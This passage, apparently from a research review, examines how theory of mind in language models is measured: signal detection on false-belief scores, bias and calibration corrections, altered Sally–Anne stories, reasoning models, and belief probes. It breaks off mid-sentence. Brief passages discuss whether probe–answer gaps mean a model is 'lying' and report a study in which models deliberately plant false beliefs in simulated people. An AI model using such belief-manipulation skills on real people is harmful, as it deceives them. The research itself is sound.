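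One reason to prefer log-odds is that an ideal reasoner adds prior expectations and evidence on this scale. If the reasoner learns that one answer is right in 80% of cases rather than 50%, its log-odds should move by log 4, or 1.39, whatever the other evidence. Language models don't quite do this. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked models whether a human or an AI wrote various German texts and told them how common each kind was. Base models moved their log-odds by less than the stated change in prior odds warranted, and most models with further training moved them by more.

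We can at least test whether "thinks" adds a constant to the log-odds. If it does, Sean's absence should shift the log-odds by the same amount after "Sean thinks the book is in the" as after "Sean goes to get the book from the". Published accuracies allow a rough version of this test.

### Sensitivity and threshold in the OLMo 2 results

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates how well an observer can tell two things apart from how readily the observer gives one of the answers. For Sean's story, a *hit* is naming Start when the belief is false, and a *false alarm* is naming Start when the belief is true. Each passage gives the observer some evidence for Start. In the standard version, which *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) describes for a memory task, this evidence follows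 a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on +d′/2 when the belief is false and −d′/2 when it is true. The observer answers Start when the evidence exceeds a criterion *c*.

Sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the two curves. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the usual estimates from the hit rate *H* and the false-alarm rate *F*:

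d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A negative *c* means the observer is biased toward naming Start.

At the end of pre-training, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scores far higher on false-belief passages after "thinks" than after an action sentence, but its sensitivity (d′) is lower. After "thinks", its accuracy is 0.938 on false-belief passages and 0.188 on true-belief ones, so its balanced accuracy, the mean of the two, is 0.563. Its hit rate is 0.938 and its false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.188 = 0.812. The corresponding z-scores are 1.54 and 0.89, and d′ is the difference between them, about 0.65. After an action sentence, its accuracy is 0.542 on false-belief passages and 0.896 on true-belief ones, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.719 and a d′ of about 1.36.

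Kouwenhoven and colleagues do not report d′ or *c*. The values below apply the two formulas to their accuracies for all four sizes.

| OLMo 2 model and closing sentence | Balanced accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, "thinks" | 52% | 0.13 | +0.61 |
| 1B, action | 51% | 0.07 | +0.71 |
| 7B, "thinks" | 63% | 0.65 | +0.17 |
| 7B, action | 52% | 0.68 | +1.98 |
| 13B, "thinks" | 56% | 0.65 | −1.21 |
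| 13B, action | 72% | 1.36 | +0.58 |
| 32B, "thinks" | 67% | 1.66 | −1.21 |
| 32B, action | 79% | 1.64 | −0.15 |

The 7-billion-parameter model made no false alarms after action sentences, so its d′ can't be calculated from the raw counts, because z(0) is infinite. The value in the table uses a common correction, described in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which adds 0.5 to the count of hits or false alarms and 1 to the number of passages. The model named Start only twice in 96 passages, so its d′ of 0.68 is a very rough estimate.

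Separating bias from sensitivity changes the interpretation of two results. First, in the largest model, sensitivity (d′) is practically the same after both closing sentences, and almost all of the crossover is a change in bias (*c*). "Thinks" makes this model more likely to say "box" but barely changes how well it uses what Sean saw. Second, accuracy on true-belief stories with "thinks" falls from 75% in the smallest model to 35% in the largest because the larger models lean much more strongly towards Start. They also tell the two kinds of story apart much better, with d′ rising from about 0.1 to 1.7.

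Balanced accuracy would not have revealed this, because it differs by 12 points between the two sentences in the largest model even though d′ does not differ. Two models can also have similar balanced accuracy but behave differently. Dong and colleagues compared Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini on deciding when to call a tool, such as a search function. Their balanced accuracies were 0.65 and 0.64, but Gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples, including many where it should not have.

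Bias can push accuracy on one kind of story far below chance, as with the 13-billion-parameter model's score of 18.8%, but Laubrock points out that it can't push sensitivity (d′) below chance. If a model favoured the box *more* when Sean had watched the move, d′ would be negative, and changing the threshold wouldn't correct its answers.

### How firm the numbers are

In the 13-billion-parameter model, sensitivity (d′) was 0.71 lower after "thinks" than after an action sentence, but this difference is uncertain because each accuracy is based on 48 passages. If the passages were independent, the standard error of d′ would be about 0.35 after "thinks" and 0.30 after an action sentence. The difference would then be about one and a half times its own standard error, which chance could easily produce.

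The 48 passages are also not independent, because they are 12 scenarios in four orderings each. If a model always treated the four orderings alike, each cell would in effect have 12 observations, and the standard errors would double. Laubrock faced the same issue with AI texts derived from human originals, and resampled whole groups of related texts instead of single ones. A false-belief study can do the same by repeatedly drawing scenarios at random, keeping all versions of each scenario together, and recalculating the result. Adding scenarios would help much more than adding orderings of the same 12.

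The normal curves may not have the same width either. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested three language models on factual questions, using each model's log probability for its own answer as the evidence. The evidence varied more for correct answers than for incorrect ones in all 42 conditions. Cacioli measured this with the slope of the line relating z(H) to z(F) as the threshold moves. Equal widths give a slope of 1, and the slopes for the two instruction-tuned models were mostly between 0.5 and 0.65.

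If the two distributions of evidence have unequal widths, d′ changes even when only the threshold moves. A line with a slope of 0.67 passes through both of the 13-billion-parameter model's results, so a single level of sensitivity would explain both if the model's evidence varied about one and a half times as much across false-belief passages as across true-belief ones. The apparent drop after "thinks" would then disappear. This is only a possibility, because Cacioli's evidence measure is not the log-odds of two location words. Anyone with the 192 log-odds could check it by comparing their spread in the two kinds of passage.

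Scores near 100% can also make d′ and *c* impossible to tell apart. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), hit rates were so close to 100% that both measures depended only on the false-alarm rate. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 comes close to this after "thinks", with 47 of 48 false-belief passages right. One more error would lower its d′ from 1.66 to 1.36.

### What the different corrections remove

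| Correction | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Counterbalancing | The benefit a model gets from preferring an order or a letter | The preference itself, which still causes errors |
| Subtracting a baseline from a neutral text | Any preference that the neutral text also triggers, usually for one of the words | Preferences that only the full story triggers |
| A threshold fitted on other scenarios | The average lean towards Start or End | Word preferences peculiar to one scenario |
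| Ranking all passages | Any constant lean, with no threshold to choose | Word preferences peculiar to one scenario |
| Ranking within matched pairs | Constant leans and a scenario's word preferences | Shortcuts tied to what the character saw |

Counterbalancing is the mildest of these corrections. It stops a preference for the first location from raising a model's average score, but the model's answers remain as biased as before.

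Baseline subtraction became popular with *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), which called it contextual calibration. The researchers gave the model the usual prompt with a content-free input, such as "N/A", recorded the probability of each answer, and used those probabilities to adjust the model's answers to real inputs. On AGNews, a set of news items to sort by topic, the correction raised the accuracy of a 175-billion-parameter model from 43.9% to 73.9% without examples in the prompt. With four examples, accuracy rose from 61.0% to 85.9%, and the standard deviation between different choices of examples fell from 10.9 points to 1.3. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) summarises the work as showing that models favoured answers that were frequent among the examples, answers that came last, and common words.

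Pointwise mutual information, the division that Holtzman and colleagues proposed, is the same operation with a different baseline. Both methods subtract the log-odds of "box" versus "basket" after the neutral text. This subtraction can reverse a conclusion, as it did in the quiz experiment by Wigbels and colleagues. One of their scores measured whether a model was right on the same questions as the person. Training raised that score by 6.1 percentage points without the baseline but lowered it by 3.3 points with it.

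Subtracting the baseline can't change *s*, however. Sean's two stories end in the same sentence, and if both receive the same baseline, it cancels when we take the difference between their log-odds. The correction can fix the forced choices of a sensitive model that strongly prefers one word, but it can't increase a model's sensitivity.

Fitting a threshold targets the bias directly. Researchers find the log-odds value that best separates false-belief from true-belief passages in 11 scenarios, apply it to the twelfth, and repeat this for each scenario in turn. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which studies how to detect errors from a model's activations, similarly sets its thresholds on scores for cases left out of training, to avoid fitting accidents of the data. If the equal-width model holds, a perfectly placed threshold would give the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 about 80% on both kinds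 of story after "thinks", instead of 98% and 35%. The 13-billion-parameter model would reach only about 63% on each.

Fitting a threshold in the same way doesn't work for the fact question, because its right answer is always End. The best threshold would never allow Start, so the model would score 100% without reading the story. The stories in which Anna puts the book back would solve this problem too.

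Ranking passages by their log-odds avoids the need for a threshold. The usual measure is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen false-belief passage has higher log-odds than a randomly chosen true-belief one. An AUC of 50% means no sensitivity, and the measure doesn't assume that the log-odds follow normal curves. A stricter comparison uses only matched pairs, and counts how often the log-odds are higher when Sean misses the move than when he watches it in the same story. This also cancels any preference for "box" over "basket", but it gives a shift of 0.01 the same weight as a shift of 3, so the average shift should be reported too.

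Correcting for bias also matters for later claims about activations. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) compares what a probe can read from vision-language models' activations with the answers the models give when they compare images. In one test, calibrating the answers closed the gap entirely for the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, so what had looked like information missing from the answers was only bias in them. For the 8-billion-parameter version, a gap of about 20 percentage points remained.

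### Choosing a neutral story

A neutral text should give a careful reader no reason to prefer either location. "N/A" may not be neutral in this sense. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a task in which the model judges whether a sentence answers a question. When "N/A" replaced both the sentence and the question, the model favoured a match, perhaps because the two strings were identical. Subtracting this result would have introduced a new bias.

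The simplest baseline for Sean's story is to give the model only the closing sentence, "Sean thinks the book is in the", and check whether "box" is more likely than "basket" as the next word. But the real passages mention both words twice, which probably changes how likely each one is.

One could instead keep the story but leave out whether Sean was in the room when Anna moved the book. This version isn't neutral, because many readers would guess that he missed the move, since the story would otherwise hardly be worth telling. Subtracting its result would remove that reasonable inference along with the bias.

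A more defensible baseline mentions both containers as often and in the same order as the real story, but gives Sean no information about where his book is. In this story, a room contains a box and a basket, Sean has never been there, and somebody has put his book away. Neither location is Start or End, so this baseline measures only preferences for words and positions. It can't measure a lean towards the *old* location, because the story has no old location. To measure that lean, researchers need the midpoint between the false-belief and true-belief versions, which is *b* itself, and they should estimate it from scenarios other than the one they are scoring.

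A bias toward a word also differs from a bias toward a kind of answer, and rephrasing the question can separate them. Dong and colleagues asked models whether using a tool was wise, then reversed the question ("Is using the tool a mistake?") so that "No" meant going ahead. A bias toward the word "No" makes a model look cautious on the first question and bold on the second. In four of the 16 models tested, this bias explained nearly all the apparent caution, while the other 12 were cautious with both wordings. A belief question could be reversed too. For example, the right way to complete "Sean would be surprised to find the book in the" is "basket" when Sean missed the move. Such sentences may be harder to follow, which would also lower sensitivity.

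Researchers have to measure the baseline for each model, whatever the text. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* found some models strongly biased toward answering yes and others strongly biased toward answering no, so a correction that works for one model may make another's bias worse.

### Is the effect of "thinks" a bias or knowledge?

Researchers who fit separate thresholds for "thinks" sentences and action sentences will remove most of the crossover. They reasonably disagree about whether that is an improvement.

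Using separate thresholds is justified because the story determines what Sean believes. If he watched Anna move the book, he thinks it is in the basket, however people generally use the verb "thinks". The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 still named the old location in 39 of 48 such passages, which can't reflect his belief. Separate thresholds also allow a fair comparison between the two wordings. The 32-billion-parameter model seems to understand action sentences better when a single threshold is set at zero, but it does equally well on both wordings when each has its own threshold.

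However, the model may have learned its lean towards the old location from a real pattern in English. Suppose that when a text has just stated a fact, four out of five sentences beginning "Sean thinks" go on to report a mistaken belief. A good predictor of text should then raise the log-odds of the old location by 1.39 before taking any other evidence into account. Trott and colleagues found that human readers also lean towards the old location, by about as much as models usually do. Removing the lean would make the model worse at predicting what people write and, in this respect, less like the people it is compared with. It would also make the comparison unequal, because the human accuracy of 82.7% was calculated without any such correction.

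Both sides can accept that such knowledge should be a starting point that clear evidence overrides. "Ed watches as Seana moves the keys" is very clear evidence. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the lean after "thinks" is 1.21 standard deviations, while what the character saw moves the evidence by only about 0.32 to either side of the midpoint. The model's weak response to the story is therefore a bigger problem than its association of "thinks" with mistaken beliefs.

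Whether to correct for the lean should therefore depend on the claim. If the claim is that a model is sensitive to what Sean saw, it makes sense to correct each wording separately. If the claim is that the model answers correctly, or as people do, the lean is part of the behaviour and should stay. A fact question that avoids the problem is harder to find, because it has no counterpart to "thinks". Subtracting a separate baseline from each question could remove what the model has learned about the verb along with its lean.

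### Probabilities that match accuracy

A model's probabilities can be perfectly calibrated without any sensitivity. If it assigns 50% each to the box and the basket in every passage, it will be right half the time, matching its 50% confidence, even though its probabilities don't depend on the story. Cacioli makes this criticism of expected calibration error, the standard measure, which averages the difference between confidence and accuracy.

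In Cacioli's data, an instruction-tuned Llama 3 had a smaller calibration error than Mistral 7B (0.089 against 0.112), but Mistral had the higher sensitivity on a version of d′ that allows for unequal widths (1.97 against 1.39). Cacioli concludes that Mistral discriminates better and only needs a different threshold. However, Llama had the higher AUC (0.77 against 0.71), and Cacioli warns that Mistral's d′ values depend on how the data are grouped. These results show why a study should use more than one measure of sensitivity, but they are weaker evidence about which model is better. Kraisingkorn and colleagues also found that better calibration can come with worse ranking. After writing out reasons, several of their models stated better-calibrated probabilities but ranked shoppers less accurately.

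Language models tend to be overconfident. On the items that Hou and colleagues used to test this, 54 models were right 65.9% of the time with an average confidence of 85.9%, while people were right 72.2% of the time with an average confidence of 79.3%. The models' confidence was also a poorer guide than people's to which answers were right. Asking a model to state its confidence as a percentage may not give a usable measure, since Torrielli and colleagues found no useful signal in such numbers from any of their four models.

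A model's poor calibration can be mistaken for lying. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) studied why probes often judge facts more accurately than a model's answers do, a gap some researchers had described as the model lying. In two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration where the answer was uncertain. Cases where a probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong were rare on two of the three datasets.

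### Why raw gaps are not comparable across models

The usual remedy for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found to be the simplest method and often the most effective. It divides every logit by one number, the temperature *T*, chosen to make the right answers in a separate set of labelled examples as probable as possible. For two single-token words, the log-odds become

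[z(Start) − z(End)] / T

where *z* again stands for a logit. Dividing by a positive number can't change a sign, so every forced choice stays the same. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes the same for accuracy in general. The ranking of passages doesn't change either, nor does d′.

The size of the log-odds depends on a model's calibration. Suppose a model's log-odds on the belief question are +4 when Sean misses the move and −2 when he watches it. With a temperature of 2, they become +2 and −1. The shift falls from 6 to 3, and *b* and *s* are both halved, though the model gives the same answers to the same stories. A shift of 6 in one model and 3 in another may therefore mean only that the first gives more extreme probabilities. The average shift of 1.5 across 41 models calls for the same caution, because models with extreme logits count for more in it.

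To compare models, researchers can use d′ or AUC, or divide the shift by the spread of the log-odds across passages. They can also scale every model's temperature first, but should choose *T* on material other than the belief questions. If *T* were chosen on the belief questions, a model that is often wrong because of its lean would receive a high temperature, which would make its sensitivity appear smaller. Temperature scaling can't remove the lean, because it shrinks *b* and *s* alike.

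Locations of more than one token are an exception. Their softmax sums don't cancel, so a new temperature can change whether "cupboard" or "box" ranks higher. Temperature also changes which answers models write when they are sampled, and therefore which answers are judged. When Cacioli raised the sampling temperature from 0.1 to 2.0, AUC rose by 0.07 to 0.15 while accuracy fell, in one model from 59.2% to 33.6%. Scoring two fixed words after a fixed story avoids this problem.

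### What a study should report

Most of what readers need is cheap to publish, because researchers who have the log-odds can calculate it without running the model again.

- The average log-odds for each combination of story and question, with the total probability on the two words. Readers can work out *b*, *s* and both gaps from these.
- Accuracy on false-belief and true-belief stories separately, for each closing sentence, and never false-belief accuracy alone.
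- A measure of sensitivity that needs no threshold, such as AUC or the share of matched pairs in the right order, next to d′ and *c* if the study uses them.
- Scores before and after any bias correction, with the full neutral text, and a statement of which scenarios set the threshold.
- The number of independent scenarios, and intervals from resampling whole scenarios.
- For comparisons between models, a measure that does not depend on the scale of the logits, or the temperature used for each model.

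## Altered stories and written answers

A model can score well on Sean's story, even after bias correction, because it has learned how such stories usually end. To test for this, researchers change one detail so that the right answer flips, but keep most of the familiar wording. For example, if the box and the basket were glass, Sean would see the book in the basket as soon as he came back. A model that relies on the story's resemblance to Sally–Anne would still answer "box".

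Most altered stories are unusual true-belief stories. The ordinary true-belief version states that Sean watches the move, but in an altered story the model has to infer what he knows from less direct evidence, such as a glass container or a phone call.

### The transparent bag

*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) responds to an early version of a study by Michal Kosinski, which had concluded that the best language models performed about as well as nine-year-old children. Ullman altered two of Kosinski's stories and gave them to GPT-3.5, the model that had done best in that study. Like Kosinski, he compared the probabilities of the possible completions.

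In the first story, a bag is full of popcorn but its label says "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag and can't see inside, reads the label. After "She believes that the bag is full of", GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of 99%, which is correct. Ullman then changed the bag to transparent plastic, so Sam can see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" 95% and "popcorn" 0%.

In the second story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box. Ullman made four changes to each story, and GPT-3.5 failed all eight versions:

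| Change | Wrong answer | Its probability |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | chocolate | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | chocolate | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her it is popcorn | chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | chocolate | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | chest (replaces the basket) | 94% |
| The cat is *on* the containers, and John looks around | basket | 97% |
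| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | basket | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | basket | 99% |

The wording of the last sentence mattered here too. When the question about Mark ended in "will look for the cat in the" instead of "thinks that the cat is in the", the probability of "basket" fell from 99% to 54%. Some of GPT-3.5's errors may therefore occur because the word "thinks" makes the old location a more likely answer. With the transparent bag, the model correctly completed "She is delighted to have found this bag. She loves eating", giving "popcorn" 58% and "chocolate" 36%. Ullman first reported a failure on this sentence as well, but traced it to an accidental double space in the story, which had made "chocolate" the more likely answer.

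Ullman tested only eight versions of two stories, but argues that such failures should count for more than a model's average score. A machine that correctly answers a hundred easy multiplications but fails completely on 213 × 261 has probably not learned to multiply, despite its high average.

### Shortcuts, contamination and stricter scoring

*Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Shapira, Levy and colleagues, 2023) tested Ullman's kinds of alteration more systematically. According to *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were each right only 18.8% of the time in that study when the container was transparent. Guessing between the two options would give 50%, so the models were applying a wrong rule fairly consistently. Shapira and colleagues concluded that models pass the standard stories through shallow shortcuts, such as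 cues that usually accompany the right answer. The Clever Hans of their title was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from the people around him.

Training-data contamination, where a model has already seen the test or something close to it, would produce the same pattern. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, compared language models with 1,907 people and found that GPT-4 performed at or above the human level on false-belief tasks. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, note that critics consider this an overestimate because the tasks came from earlier publications that were probably in GPT-4's training data. Keller and Eisenmann contrast this result with a study using newly written theory-of-mind tasks, in which GPT-4 scored about ten percentage points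 below people.

New stories prevent contamination only for a while. Hu and colleagues warn that companies continually update closed models with new test items. Ullman chose not to publish a program that generates altered stories because models could be trained on its output, and he apologised in a footnote because his paper would probably have the same effect. Contamination can also lower a score, since a model trained on many copies of the Sally–Anne story may name the old location, which is wrong in most altered versions.

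Kosinski's final paper, published in 2024, addresses both problems. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 40 new false-belief tasks. A model gets credit for a task only if it also solves matched true-belief versions and reversed versions, in which the two answers change places. It therefore earns no credit by always naming the old location, following the label or preferring one word. GPT-4, one of 11 models tested, solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children. The early version, which scored answers less strictly, had put even the weaker GPT-3.5 at the level of nine-year-olds.

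Kosinski points out that Ullman used only two of the 40 tasks and that his eight versions were true-belief scenarios, in a reply quoted by Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser (2025) in *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models*. This is a fair description, but it doesn't explain the failures. GPT-4 solved 90% of Kosinski's unexpected-contents tasks and still failed about four times out of five when the container was transparent. Passing one set of true-belief controls evidently doesn't mean a model can handle every way a character might learn the truth. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, acknowledge Kosinski's controls but want researchers to rule out other explanations, such as learned associations, as they do in animal studies.

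All these scores come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which much stronger models have since replaced. The disagreement about how to interpret such scores still applies to newer models.

### A missing belief or a misread scene

A model that answers that Sam expects chocolate may have no representation of her belief. Or it may represent her belief but have failed to infer that she could see the popcorn. Ullman says that some of the errors could come from a poor understanding of the scene.

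Pi and colleagues tested this by adding the missing steps to the story one at a time. They used 14 scenarios in which a character finds a transparent container with a misleading label and is delighted. Each model had to choose what the character loves eating, and the researchers collected 20 written answers per scenario from each.

| Version of the story | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 22% | 20% |
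| … "that anyone can see inside of" | 19% | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| … and recognizes what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| … and recognizes what the label says | not tested | 27% |
| … and visualizes what is inside | not tested | 56% |

Explaining what "transparent" means didn't help. Saying that the character looked at the container helped somewhat, and saying that she recognized the contents raised GPT-4's accuracy to 90%. The last two rows rule out some simpler explanations. A sentence of the same length about recognizing the label helped much less, so GPT-4 didn't improve just because the label was further from the question. Mentioning another mental act, visualizing, produced only part of the improvement.

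Keller and Eisenmann take this as evidence that many of the errors come from a limited grasp of the physical world rather than a failure to represent beliefs. But a story that says the character recognizes the contents almost states her belief. GPT-4's 90% shows that it can use a mental state once the story supplies it. Working out the mental state is a large part of what a false-belief story is supposed to test, and Pi and colleagues themselves say that the step from looking to recognizing is arguably a crucial part of theory of mind.

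The misreading explanation also doesn't fit all of Ullman's examples. Sam knows what is in the bag because she filled it herself, and Mark knows where the cat is because he put it there, so neither needs to look. Pi and colleagues tested only transparent containers, so their result can't explain these errors.

A wrong answer to an altered story is good evidence that a model doesn't track beliefs reliably, but weak evidence that it doesn't represent them at all. GPT-4 could have represented the character's belief but got its content wrong. Pi and colleagues report that the human participants in Strachan and colleagues' study also did rather badly with transparent containers, so this alteration is less trivial than it looks. Researchers should test people on altered stories before treating a model's failure as a sign that it lacks something people have.

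### Reasoning models on altered stories

Researchers mostly test the models of 2025 and 2026 on their written answers, which can differ from the result of a forced choice between two logits. CogBattery scored the written answers of open-weight models. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) did the same for four models that write out their reasoning: GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok-3-mini and Claude. Only Claude's reasoning could be switched off, so the paper tested Claude with and without it.

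The researchers worried that newer models had trained on Ullman's paper, so they wrote new stories on the same principles. In one, a box labelled "nike shoes" contains children's toys. For each question, a model earned two points for a correct answer with correct reasoning, and one point for coming close or for correcting a mistake. The averages below cover seven altered stories with two questions each.

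| Model | All seven stories | Without the two hardest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude with reasoning | 71% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 85% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 64% | 90% |
| Grok-3-mini | 64% | 90% |
| Claude without reasoning | 50% | 70% |

Reasoning clearly helped Claude, but the exact figures mean little because each alteration had only one story. The two hardest stories were the one with transparent containers and the one with an object lying *on* a piece of furniture. Only GPT-5 scored any marks on either, getting half marks for the transparent containers.

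In the second of these stories, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school. Lin moves it onto a suitcase, and then Adu comes back. The expected answer is that Adu thinks the flower is on the suitcase, because the flower is in plain view. In its reasoning, Claude described the story as a classic false-belief task and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the story is hard for models because solving it requires picturing the scene.

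The test's wording could be a simpler explanation for these zeros. In Ullman's version, the character looks around the room. The new version leaves this out and still says that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away. One of the questions is where he "will look for" the flower, which suggests that he hasn't noticed it yet. A careful person might well answer "chest", and the study has no human scores to show how many would, so the zeros are weak evidence against the models.

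De Haan and colleagues also reproduce Kim and colleagues' 2025 results on a reworded version of ToMi, the set of program-generated stories that had earlier been hard for GPT-3. The "effort" setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Model | False-belief questions | True-belief questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (no written reasoning) | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
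| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |
| o1, low effort | 98.5% | 37.0% | 67.8% |
| o1, high effort | 97.0% | 49.0% | 73.0% |

With more reasoning, o3-mini became almost perfect on false-belief questions but got most true-belief questions wrong, so its average stayed the same. Much of its apparent progress therefore comes from a stronger tendency to attribute false beliefs. It may also have become better at telling true-belief from false-belief cases. If each wrong answer named the other location, its sensitivity (d′) rose from about 0.7 at low effort to 2.0 at high effort, although scores so close to 100% make the second value unreliable. In o1, more reasoning improved the true-belief score and hardly changed the false-belief score, so reasoning doesn't always strengthen the tendency to attribute false beliefs.

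### Predicting a belief and acting on it

A model can say what a character believes and still fail to use that information when it has to act. Riemer and colleagues argue in a 2025 position paper, *Theory of Mind Benchmarks Are Broken for Large Language Models*, that most tests measure only whether a model can predict other agents, not whether it responds sensibly to those predictions. Hu and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 could track beliefs in social situations but struggled to use this information to decide how to act.

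The best reply is that acting takes more than knowing what someone believes. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) asked models to create beliefs by moving people and objects around a simulated building. One goal might be for Olivia to be in the cafeteria, believing the laptop is in the break room when it is in reception. The model can bring Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send her to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop to reception. Tasks combined up to three such goals, and the model had to achieve them all at once. So a model could understand Olivia's belief perfectly and still fail because it planned poorly.

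To measure the cost of this extra demand, Slater and colleagues also turned each task into a story with questions about who believed what. A model passed this version only if it answered all the questions correctly. There were 600 tasks, of which 440 involved false beliefs:

| | Answered all questions | Created the false beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.8% | 79.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 47.5% |
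| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9% | 36.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1% | 33.6% |
| People | not tested | 54.8% |

Three of these models were much better at answering than at acting, as Riemer and colleagues would predict, but GPT-5 did about equally well at both. The gap is therefore not a general feature of language models. (Two older Claude models almost never created a false belief.)

GPT-5's results still support part of the objection. It created the required beliefs in 82% of the tasks where it had answered every question correctly, and in 73% of the tasks where it had got at least one wrong. Its answers therefore only weakly predicted whether it would act successfully. If it used the same record of Olivia's belief to answer and to act, one would expect a stronger link, although careless errors in either version would weaken it.

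GPT-5 also beat the 40 human participants, who each did 15 of the tasks, but the comparison isn't exact. The participants used a click-and-drag display because people had done unexpectedly badly with text in a pilot, and the researchers had excluded anyone who failed two practice tasks. GPT-5's success rate varied more than people's between settings such as a hotel and a hospital, which Slater and colleagues think may reflect a reliance on associations between words.

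Games against an opponent also test this distinction. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models and people play an employee who chose whether to work or shirk in each of 150 rounds, while an employer chose whether to inspect. The employer was an algorithm that adapted to what the employee seemed to expect, so the employee earned more by anticipating its choices. In some conditions, the researchers prompted the model to predict the employer's next move before choosing its own.

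| Model | Average payoff, ordinary prompt | Average payoff, predicting first | Accuracy of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Above chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | At chance |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Below chance |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | not tested | not tested |

GPT-5, and GPT-4.1 with the prediction prompt, earned about as much as the 67 human players. But all three models that made predictions earned far more with the prompt than without it, including the two whose predictions were no better than a coin toss. The prompt may have helped them by making their choices harder to exploit, since players and models that switched more often between working and shirking tended to earn more. Good results in such a game therefore don't by themselves show that a model anticipates its opponent.

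In a second game, rock-paper-scissors, the opponents reasoned at three different depths. GPT-5 adapted to each of them and did better than people. Both games test whether a player can predict an opponent from its past moves, which is a different problem from working out what Sean saw. The results are better evidence of whether models can use predictions than of how they handle false-belief stories.

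### A represented belief or a written derivation

When a reasoning model answers correctly after writing several paragraphs, it may have represented the other agent's belief in its activations from the start, or it may have worked out the belief in writing and then repeated its conclusion.

De Haan and colleagues think reasoning mainly makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach. They cite earlier research in which training for reasoning made models more likely to produce solutions that the underlying models already found on some attempts. Claude's results fit this view, because it earned 70% of the points on the five easier stories even with reasoning switched off. In one of these stories, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and writes the misleading label himself. Claude first answered that Jake believed the box held Nike shoes. When the researchers asked "Why?", it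 corrected itself and explained that Jake had just put the toys there. Claude could evidently connect Jake's action with his belief, though the question may also have hinted that its first answer was wrong.

A model that works out a character's belief in writing may also represent that belief internally. To write that Adu doesn't know about the move, the model has to connect his absence with what Lin did, so its activations must contain the information for this by then. But it may combine that information only when it starts writing about Adu, and might never have done so from reading the story alone. The written reasoning can't show which happened, because reasoning models don't always mention what led them to an answer.

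Researchers could interrupt the model's reasoning, change "Adu doesn't know" to "Adu saw", and let the model continue. If the answer changes to fit the edited sentence, the model is relying on its own text. If the answer still matches the original story, the model has kept information about Adu from it. With an open-weight model, researchers could also look for Adu's belief in the activations at the end of the story, before the model writes anything.

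## Decoding a character's belief from activations

Researchers use probes to look for a character's belief in a model's activations. Later studies have followed the approach of *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024), which used BigToM, a set of stories that GPT-4 wrote by filling in 200 templates.

### How the probe is trained

In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. The researchers end each version with one of two statements, which gives four texts. Each text gets two labels, one for whether the statement is true (the view of an all-knowing reader) and one for whether Noor would think it is true.

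| Version | Statement: the pitcher contains … | Reader's view | Noor's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | almond milk | true | true |
| Noor sees the swap | oat milk | false | false |
| Noor misses the swap | almond milk | true | false |
| Noor misses the swap | oat milk | false | true |

The researchers run each text through the model and save the activations at the last token. They then fit a logistic regression, which applies the logistic function to a weighted sum of the activations to give the probability that the label is "true":

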